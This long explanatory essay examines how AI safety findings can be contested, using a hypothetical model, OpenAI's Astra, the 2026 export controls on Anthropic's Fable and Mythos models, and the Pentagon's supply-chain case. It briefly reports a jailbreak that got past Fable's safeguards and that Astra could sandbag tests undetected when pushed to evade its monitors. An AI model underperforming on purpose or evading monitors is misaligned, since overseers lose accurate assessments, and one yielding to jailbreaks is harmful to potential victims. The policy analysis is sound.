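# Who should be able to contest an AI safety finding, and how

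## What a safety finding is and what it means to contest one

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, somebody usually tests whether the model could help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A safety finding is a conclusion from that work that is used to make a decision. It judges the model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards or whether it is acceptable to release. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make these findings about their own models, under policies they wrote. Governments make them too. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models (the most capable ones), and in June 2026 the US government put export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

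Contesting a finding means asking someone who has the power to change it to do so. A critical essay about a company's tests doesn't count unless the company, or someone with authority over it, has to respond. Nuclear regulators, medicines agencies and patent offices have had decades to work out who may contest a decision, whom they may ask and what happens while the challenge is pending, but much of this is still undecided for AI.

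In a hypothetical example, a company called Alder has built a model named Wren. A government agency wants to know whether Wren could help criminals, so it has the model try to break into 40 practice networks. Under the agency's rule, a model that breaks into 20 or more has a dangerous hacking capability. Wren breaks into 23. Alder then adds a filter to refuse hacking requests. The agency's testers send 200 disguised requests, and 12 get past the filter. The agency decides this is too many and allows Alder to sell Wren only to vetted security firms.

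### From a test score to a decision

The agency has made three findings: Wren has a dangerous capability, its safeguards fail, and Alder may release it only to a restricted group. One finding can be right while another is wrong, because a model with a dangerous capability may still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company released in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both forms have the same underlying capability, so a dispute about Fable's release would mostly be about those safeguards.

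OpenAI made all three findings publicly for its model Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of the company's two danger levels for hacking ability. It also judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, with the most advanced hacking functions going at first to a small group of testers. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

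Getting from a test score to a release decision takes several judgments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold" that the company sets in advance. The scores go into a report to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed the actual threshold. That threshold is a written description. One version of the Critical threshold, for example, requires that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The committee uses "holistic judgment" to decide what counts as "many", and it can order deeper study first. A second report covers the safeguards, the committee recommends for or against release, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar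 process of assessing the capability, then the mitigations, then whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic leaves even more to judgment. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Relying on judgment makes a result much harder to challenge. If the agency's rule is "20 networks out of 40", Alder can win by showing that the true count was 19, but if the rule is "a strong argument", Alder has to persuade someone that the agency weighed the evidence badly.

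### What a challenger can dispute

Alder might first contest the measurement. Suppose the scoring software credited Wren with four break-ins that never happened. Correcting the error would lower the score to 19, and the capability finding would no longer hold. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI on office work in regulated firms, describes a similar error. A wrong answer key marked two models as incorrect when they were correct, while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automatic check passed, and the error was found only because one result looked implausible. The study wasn't testing for dangerous capabilities, but tests that do can have the same kind of error.

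The test's format also matters. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers. Wren passed the agency's line by 7.5 points. Even with a perfect format, chance alone would typically move a score like Wren's by about 8 points, because 40 networks is a small sample.

A new measurement can sometimes settle a challenge to a finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data (contamination), so it built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on the new test.

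A high score is stronger evidence than a low one, though. A successful break-in shows that Wren can break into that network, but if it fails, a more patient user with better tools might still succeed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed the model to evade them. A challenger to a finding of danger can therefore dispute the successful break-ins themselves, while a challenger to a clearance (a finding that a model may be released) has to argue about what the testers failed to find.

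Alder could also accept the score and dispute the conclusion drawn from it. Practice networks have no security staff watching for intruders, so 23 break-ins may be weak evidence about real networks. This kind of objection has decent support. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that traditional evaluations, which use deliberately difficult or hostile prompts, may correlate poorly with how a model behaves in actual use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this problem an "evaluation gap". But tests can also understate risk. A hospital worried about Wren could point out that real criminals have months to get around the filter, while the agency's testers had perhaps a week.

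People can also contest the threshold, asking why it is 20 networks and not 10 or 30. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer. "20 out of 40" meets that standard easily but could still be the wrong number. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers cannot fix the acceptable failure rate, and that developers should not certify it for themselves, because it is a public choice that no major jurisdiction has yet made. Companies also often omit the safety margins that regulatory documents call for, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). A panel of computer scientists is well placed to check the count of Wren's break-ins, but it has no special authority on how much hacking risk the public should bear.

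Two sides who agree on all of this can still disagree about the remedy. Alder might say that a better filter and closer monitoring would be enough, and that shutting out the general public is excessive. The Astra case raises a real question of this kind. If a model is at the Critical level, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In August 2026, once OpenAI thought Astra might be at that level, it tightened its security controls and paused the work that did not yet meet them, while other work continued. Whether that satisfies the framework depends on whether the new controls count as those safeguards, which no test of Astra's hacking ability could settle.

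Finally, Alder can challenge the procedure by arguing that the agency did not show it the rule or did not let it reply. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the advocacy group Protect Democracy describes its lawsuit to obtain the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. A company that cannot read a rule can hardly show that an official broke it. An agency has a good reason to keep the exact test tasks secret, since a developer who knows them can train its model for them, but that reason is much weaker for the rule. A challenger who wins on procedure usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the first.

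### False alarms and false clearances

A false alarm is a finding that a model is dangerous when it is safe enough to release, and a false clearance is a finding that a model is safe enough to release when it is too dangerous. These errors harm different people, who differ greatly in how much they can do about them.

If the agency is wrong to restrict Wren, Alder knows on the day the letter arrives. It loses sales every week, and it has the model, test logs, engineers and lawyers it needs to contest the restriction. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of how much a developer can lose. It describes the precautions the company took after a security incident and the early warnings about Astra. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and put the overhead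 of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power it was monitoring. Those precautions may well have been justified, but a developer that suffered similar losses because of someone else's mistake would have every reason to fight. Alder's customers lose too, including security firms that wanted the model for defense.

Now suppose that the agency had accepted the filter and wrongly cleared Wren for everyone. The victims would be whichever hospitals and small businesses the criminals picked. They wouldn't know this in advance, and even after an attack they might never learn that Wren played a part. Alder and the agency would hold the evidence that the filter was weak. A hospital would have no access to the model, no information about it and no time to evaluate it. Even professional outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding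 External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

So an appeals system that only developers can use will correct false alarms but not false clearances. It also gives officials a reason to be lenient, since only a restriction can lead to a dispute. This is a reason to look for someone who could challenge clearances, not to stop Alder from appealing restrictions. Rivals have the money and expertise, though their motives are commercial. Employees often have the knowledge, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let staff report suspected breaches of their safety policies, but a company can follow its policy fully and still misjudge a model.

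### The routes open to a challenger

The cheapest route is reconsideration, in which the body that made the finding looks at it again. Alder sends the agency its evidence about the scoring software and asks for a recount. This works well for correcting slips, but it is a poor way to settle disagreements because the same people are judging their own work. In a merits appeal, a separate body may replace the finding with its own, so it can decide for itself whether Wren is dangerous. Judicial review is narrower, because the court checks whether the decision was lawful, fairly made and reasoned without deciding the technical question afresh. If Alder wins, the agency will usually have to decide again.

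The hospital may have none of these routes. It can often complain to an enforcer, such as a state attorney general, who may or may not take up the case. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reports that Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement, in which California could ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. A worried hospital would have to persuade the state to do so.

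Two legal terms, standing and deference, come up whichever route a challenger takes. Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular challenge. Alder plainly has standing to challenge a restriction on its own product, but the hospital may not, because it can point only to a possible future attack. Deference is the weight a reviewer gives to the original decision-maker's judgment. A deferential court asks whether a sensible agency could have drawn the line at 20 networks, while a court that owes no deference decides for itself whether 20 is right.

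The burden of proof is the duty to persuade, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Evidence about AI models is often inconclusive, so the burden may decide more cases than the tests do. If the agency must prove that Wren is dangerous, a score three networks over the line might not be enough. If Alder must prove that Wren is safe, and current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability, then on a strict reading Alder can never win. OpenAI took on something like this second burden in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026). It announced only that it could not "rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and imposed restrictions on that basis. A finding worded this way is hard to contest, because it can be true of a model that later turns out to be harmless.

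Interim effect is whether a finding stays in force while someone challenges it. Keeping the restriction on Wren through a nine-month appeal may leave Alder with the right to sell an obsolete model, but letting it lapse may allow the damage to happen before the ruling. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from AI, argued for early restrictions in comments on European Union rules. It supports allowing the European Commission to order interim measures to act swiftly against a serious risk.

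Review procedures also differ in who gathers the evidence. In an adversarial procedure, opposing parties gather and present it, and a neutral body decides between them. In an inquisitorial procedure, the deciding body directs the gathering and testing of evidence. Psychologists have compared the two in experiments.

### Why allow challenges, and why limit them

The most obvious reason to allow challenges is that findings are sometimes wrong, and the party with the most to lose will look hardest for the mistake. Challenges also make it harder for an official to use a safety finding to punish a company the government dislikes or to favor its competitor, because the official must later defend the reasons to someone independent. Finally, the losing party is more likely to accept the result after someone has heard and answered its case, whether that means Alder complying with a restriction or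 the hospital living with a clearance.

The most obvious drawback of an appeal is delay. An appeal of several months would have taken far longer than the 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. Money is also a concern, because Alder can hire more experts than the agency can, and an agency that expects a long fight over every restriction may settle for weaker ones.

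Hazardous details are a problem more particular to this field. A challenger who wants to check the figure of 23 break-ins needs the records of how Wren carried them out, and those records are instructions for breaking into networks. While OpenAI was testing Astra, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which the company was still reporting to the software's maintainers when it announced its finding. Publishing the full evidence that day would have revealed both flaws to attackers. Under Anthropic's policy, the public version of the company's own risk reports may omit material that could help someone cause harm, while outside reviewers see a nearly complete text under a duty of confidentiality and may publish their disagreements. A similar arrangement could work for appeals if the challenger trusts the reviewers.

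## The 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the predecessors of the 5.1 versions described above. Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, went to the general public, while Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work under Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US Commerce Department put export controls on both models, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. The controls lasted 18 days and ended through negotiation, before any court had ruled on them.

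### From release to shutdown

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found what they described as a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

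Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. A Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter (News Times, 2026) supports Anthropic's description of the letter. Lutnick cited export laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

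The order covered only foreign nationals, including customers living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to named organizations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that Fable remained under export controls, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes some sense because Commerce could name every organization that would get Mythos but could not do the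 same for the public. On June 30, Lutnick wrote that neither model needed a license any longer, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a later and fuller account, says that Amazon's technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. (The June 12 statement had mentioned only the vulnerabilities, calling them minor and previously known.) When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company named eight of the models it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

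Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She denied that the report described a jailbreak, saying the model had done the ordinary defensive work it is meant to do. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic had picked Moussouris, so she was not a neutral referee, and the administration didn't treat her as one. An unnamed source told Axios that officials saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that bringing her in may have made matters worse.

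David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's answer in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that officials acted "reluctantly" and were surprised that Anthropic would not cooperate with "a reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined (summarized in Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sacks thought a bypass that could let people operate a cyberweapon was serious almost by definition.

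The government's case is stronger than the open letter acknowledges. Anthropic had said that Mythos-class hacking skills were too dangerous for the general public, so Fable was fit for release only if its safeguards held. An outside team got past one of them within about two days. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws more effectively than any other model, although the open letter argued that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good" at this. Showing that Haiku can produce the same demonstration proves that the demonstration was harmless, but not that nobody could get anything worse out of Fable by the same route.

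Anthropic also had some evidence on that wider point. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what Amazon demonstrated, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It is much harder to judge from outside whether the technique could have unlocked more than Amazon showed.

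It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused anything. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company says that it never refused a fix and never received the details. A senior White House official told Politico, in a passage reproduced by IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort" after hours of "begging". Whether the government's request was reasonable depends on what officials asked for. Blocking one technique was feasible, and Anthropic did it in under three weeks. But Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no known method can achieve for any model.

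The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable launched, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan relay, and Anthropic had lost officials' trust by adding about 50 organizations to the list with access to Mythos. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, which Anthropic says the White House did not raise in their conversations about the jailbreak. The company was also fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, though Sacks denied any connection. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", as S&P Global (2026) reports. Anthropic spent much of June rebutting the jailbreak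 claim, but even a perfect rebuttal would not have been enough if officials were mainly worried about who had the model. The company could not tell whether they were, because the letter gave no reasons.

### What the law allowed Anthropic to do

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations authorize these letters. Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented. The letter takes effect at once. Kessler told the House committee that, unlike a decision on a license application, it does not need sign-off from the State, Defense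 and Energy departments.

The Administrative Procedure Act sets rules for public notice and formal hearings at most federal agencies and lets people ask a court to review an agency's decision. One sentence in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* exempts nearly everything done under the export control statute from these provisions. In 1991 ACUS, the federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended that Congress repeal the same exemption in an earlier export law. It considered court review entirely appropriate for these decisions if the review was designed to limit the burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress kept the exemption when it wrote the current statute in 2018.

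That leaves an internal appeal. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756*, any person "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's actions has 45 days to ask the under secretary to reconsider it. The under secretary may refuse a hearing and has no fixed deadline for deciding. The decision is final, but it must be in writing and give reasons. The original action stays in force unless the under secretary agrees to suspend it. The under secretary was Kessler, so anyone appealing would have been asking him to overrule a letter from Lutnick, the head of the department.

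Despite the exemption, a plaintiff can still argue that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. These claims are generally harder to win than an ordinary claim that the agency reasoned badly. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, tried this on June 23, when it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable and had built its product around the model, so it could point to a concrete loss if the government disputed its standing.

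Anthropic had a decent argument against the controls. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners from every country. A deemed export also requires the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's code or its weights (the numbers that make it work). Commerce could have replied that users can train a copy of a model on its answers, a risk Anthropic often warns about. Yet the same rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

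Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. The regulations define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which might cover an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. To justify banning all foreign access rather than just those answers, Commerce would then have had to show that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. A court would have had to address the technical dispute on this theory, whereas on the others it could have decided the case on the meaning of "export" without asking whether Fable was dangerous.

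No court ruled on any of these questions. Legion dropped its suit after the government lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

### Why it ended in a negotiation

Anthropic needed a quick resolution, and neither an appeal nor a lawsuit was likely to provide one. The company had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to go public. Its rivals kept selling, and the order would probably have stayed in force throughout a challenge, but Lutnick could lift it with another letter. The government also had reason to settle because, as Rozenshtein observed at the time, a long ban might have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry.

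Negotiation can also deal with problems that a court cannot. A judge might have struck down the letter and left the bypass open. During the talks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but Fable now refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted something close to this, writing that the fault "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been right that a fix would make the model less useful, although Anthropic was able to block the technique more effectively than she expected.

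CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the original safeguards, the June 12 finding looks much like a false alarm. But this is the company's paraphrase, and safeguards can be extremely strong overall and still have a single flaw. The government never conceded a mistake. Kessler told Congress in July that the US makes its own independent assessments of frontier models and that CAISI does this work for Commerce, but did not describe what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

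Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before release
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry

It described these as building on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and did not say whether the government had required any of them. Some go well beyond fixing one bypass. A company that negotiates while its product is off the market may agree to many things that no rule requires, and that it would not have to do if it won an appeal.

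### Would a severity scale have settled it?

Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners it began drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). A scorer rates a jailbreak on four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models
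- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of the technique

The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's severity level, unless capability gain is zero, in which case scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before other tools could, would have rated above 0. The same jailbreak today would rate 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

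On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding scores 0 for capability gain, and scoring stops there. An official who suspected that the same technique could draw out more of Mythos's abilities might give it a 1. Scoring would then continue, and a simple technique that others could easily find would score high on both ease and discoverability. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first score is 0 or 1, which is roughly what the two sides were already disputing.

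The scale would still have helped because it shows what to test. The test also takes little effort, since Anthropic said on June 12 that it had already confirmed other models had the level of capability in Amazon's report. If CAISI had run that comparison before the letter went out, officials would at least have had to explain why the result didn't reassure them.

But the draft does not say who decides the final score, or what a government may do at each level. A rating of 2 could justify a patch or a worldwide shutdown. Scorers can raise a level at their discretion but can never lower it. One listed reason for raising it is that no quick fix exists, which Moussouris said was true here. The baseline is also convenient for developers, because if several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak that unlocks it in any one of them gives an attacker nothing new and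 scores zero. No rating of the jailbreak would have addressed the suspicions about China or the list of Mythos users.

### A voluntary review and a request to OpenAI

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which appeared to rule out this kind of control. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to pick those partners.

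The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The order therefore gives developers no way to appeal the agency's label, and because the test is classified, they may not be able to see how the agency reached it. A voluntary system also has gaps if major developers stay out, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers. In July, Kessler suggested why they might take part. He told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway.

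OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any letter. Two White House offices made the request in late June, before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The model went at first to around 20 partners, and the government approved each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

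In OpenAI's own tests, however, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, stayed below the company's Critical threshold for hacking, Fortune (2026) reports. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing an unnamed source, reports that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, CAISI tested the model, and the administration lifted the limits in early July. General release followed on July 9. OpenAI lost about two weeks, a modest delay if officials had a real worry. But because the government had made a request rather than a formal decision, OpenAI probably lacked even the weak appeal available to Anthropic.

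### The case for a written procedure

Some critics of the June letter think the government may have been right about Fable. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that even a sound technical case needs a proper process. In June, one company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to a worldwide shutdown without independent validation or a public written record. Members of Congress made similar complaints at Kessler's hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. A Republican wanted more rulemaking, and Kessler replied that more regulation does not equal more national security.

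A serious argument supports Kessler's position. If the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, attackers would have learned about it during a notice period, while Fable was still available to hundreds of millions of people. Some emergency power to act first and explain later seems hard to avoid.

Rasser accepts this and proposes a new agency that could open a 72-hour review of an urgent threat and then impose a temporary order. The government would have the burden of proof, and the order would lapse unless an independent check and a written decision followed within 30 days. The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would provide a hearing on emergency orders. Seventy-two hours is probably long enough to check whether Haiku can reproduce an exploit, but probably not to find out what else a technique might make possible. CAISI, which Rasser would build on, has roughly 30 staff.

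Rasser's plan would mostly help developers facing restrictions. The June 30 letter and the go-ahead for GPT-5.6 allowed public release of models, and anyone who thought either decision wrongly cleared an unsafe model had even less evidence and less ability to appeal than Anthropic did. An appeal to the bureau requires a direct and adverse effect, and the mere possibility of a future attack probably doesn't qualify. Anthropic summarized CAISI's tests of Fable's safeguards in a single sentence, so outsiders had little detail to challenge.

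## The Pentagon's supply-chain finding against Anthropic in two courts

Another dispute between Anthropic and the government did reach the courts. On March 3, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, found that the company's products posed a "supply chain risk", which means roughly that a supplier might tamper with the technology it sells to the military. The finding was not based on a test of a dangerous capability. It matters here because Hegseth made it under two similar statutes at once, so two federal courts reviewed closely related findings on largely the same facts. One ruled for Anthropic in August and the other for the Pentagon in September.

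### A disagreement over contract terms

The military had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person deciding. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that the company's own training and testing indicated Claude was not safe for either use. Anthropic had therefore made something like a safety finding, which a customer was contesting.

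On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He also wrote that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and added, "This decision is final." The formal findings came the following Tuesday, and Anthropic filed in both courts on March 9.

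### What the two statutes require

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain risk | The risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or "otherwise subvert" it | The risk that "any person" may do such things to a covered technology product, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Notice and a chance to respond before the finding, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
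| Where a challenge goes | A federal district court, as an ordinary lawsuit | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
| Result for Anthropic | Won, August 27 | Lost 2-1, September 25 |

Congress wrote the older law, section 3252, because it worried that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 describe the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713 dates from 2018 and covers other agencies too. Both laws require the official to determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

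Section 3252 requires internal checks instead of notice. The secretary must consult procurement officials and tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. The statute also limits challenges in federal court, but Lawfare argued that this limit may protect only decisions to withhold information about a designation. The California court heard the case, so Anthropic could argue that the finding was badly reasoned. The export-control statute would largely have barred that argument in June.

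### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated it March 2, the first business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also the official negotiating the contract with Amodei. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said a reorganization had given his office that job, but he did not say the Pentagon had changed the regulation.

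His main concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or change how it behaves, during a military operation. Two Anthropic executives responded in sworn statements that a deployed copy of Claude is static, and that the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut off access during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

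The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and had given no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden flaw. The government could probably have argued this better, since a behavior designed to escape testing would be very hard to find. But this is true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other "black box" AI.

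#### Whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first

The Fifth Amendment requires due process before the government takes away protected interests. Courts decide how much process a case needs using the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court decision. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake (and how far better safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the burden of providing more process.

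Damage to reputation alone does not count as the loss of a protected interest, so Anthropic also had to show that it had lost a legal right. Lin compared Anthropic's position to an old case about a law that let officials post the names of excessive drinkers and barred anyone from selling them liquor. Hegseth had effectively called Anthropic an adversary of the United States and taken away its right to compete for defense contracts. The company estimated that it would lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

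Lin thought the risk of a mistake was high because the memorandum depended on a misunderstanding that Anthropic could easily have corrected. The company had known the Pentagon disliked its terms, but learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued.

Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting without warning. For example, officials may freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. She found no such emergency here. The Pentagon controlled when to deploy future models, so any danger from them did not require immediate action. Secrecy did not justify withholding a warning either, because the government had filed its whole record on the public docket.

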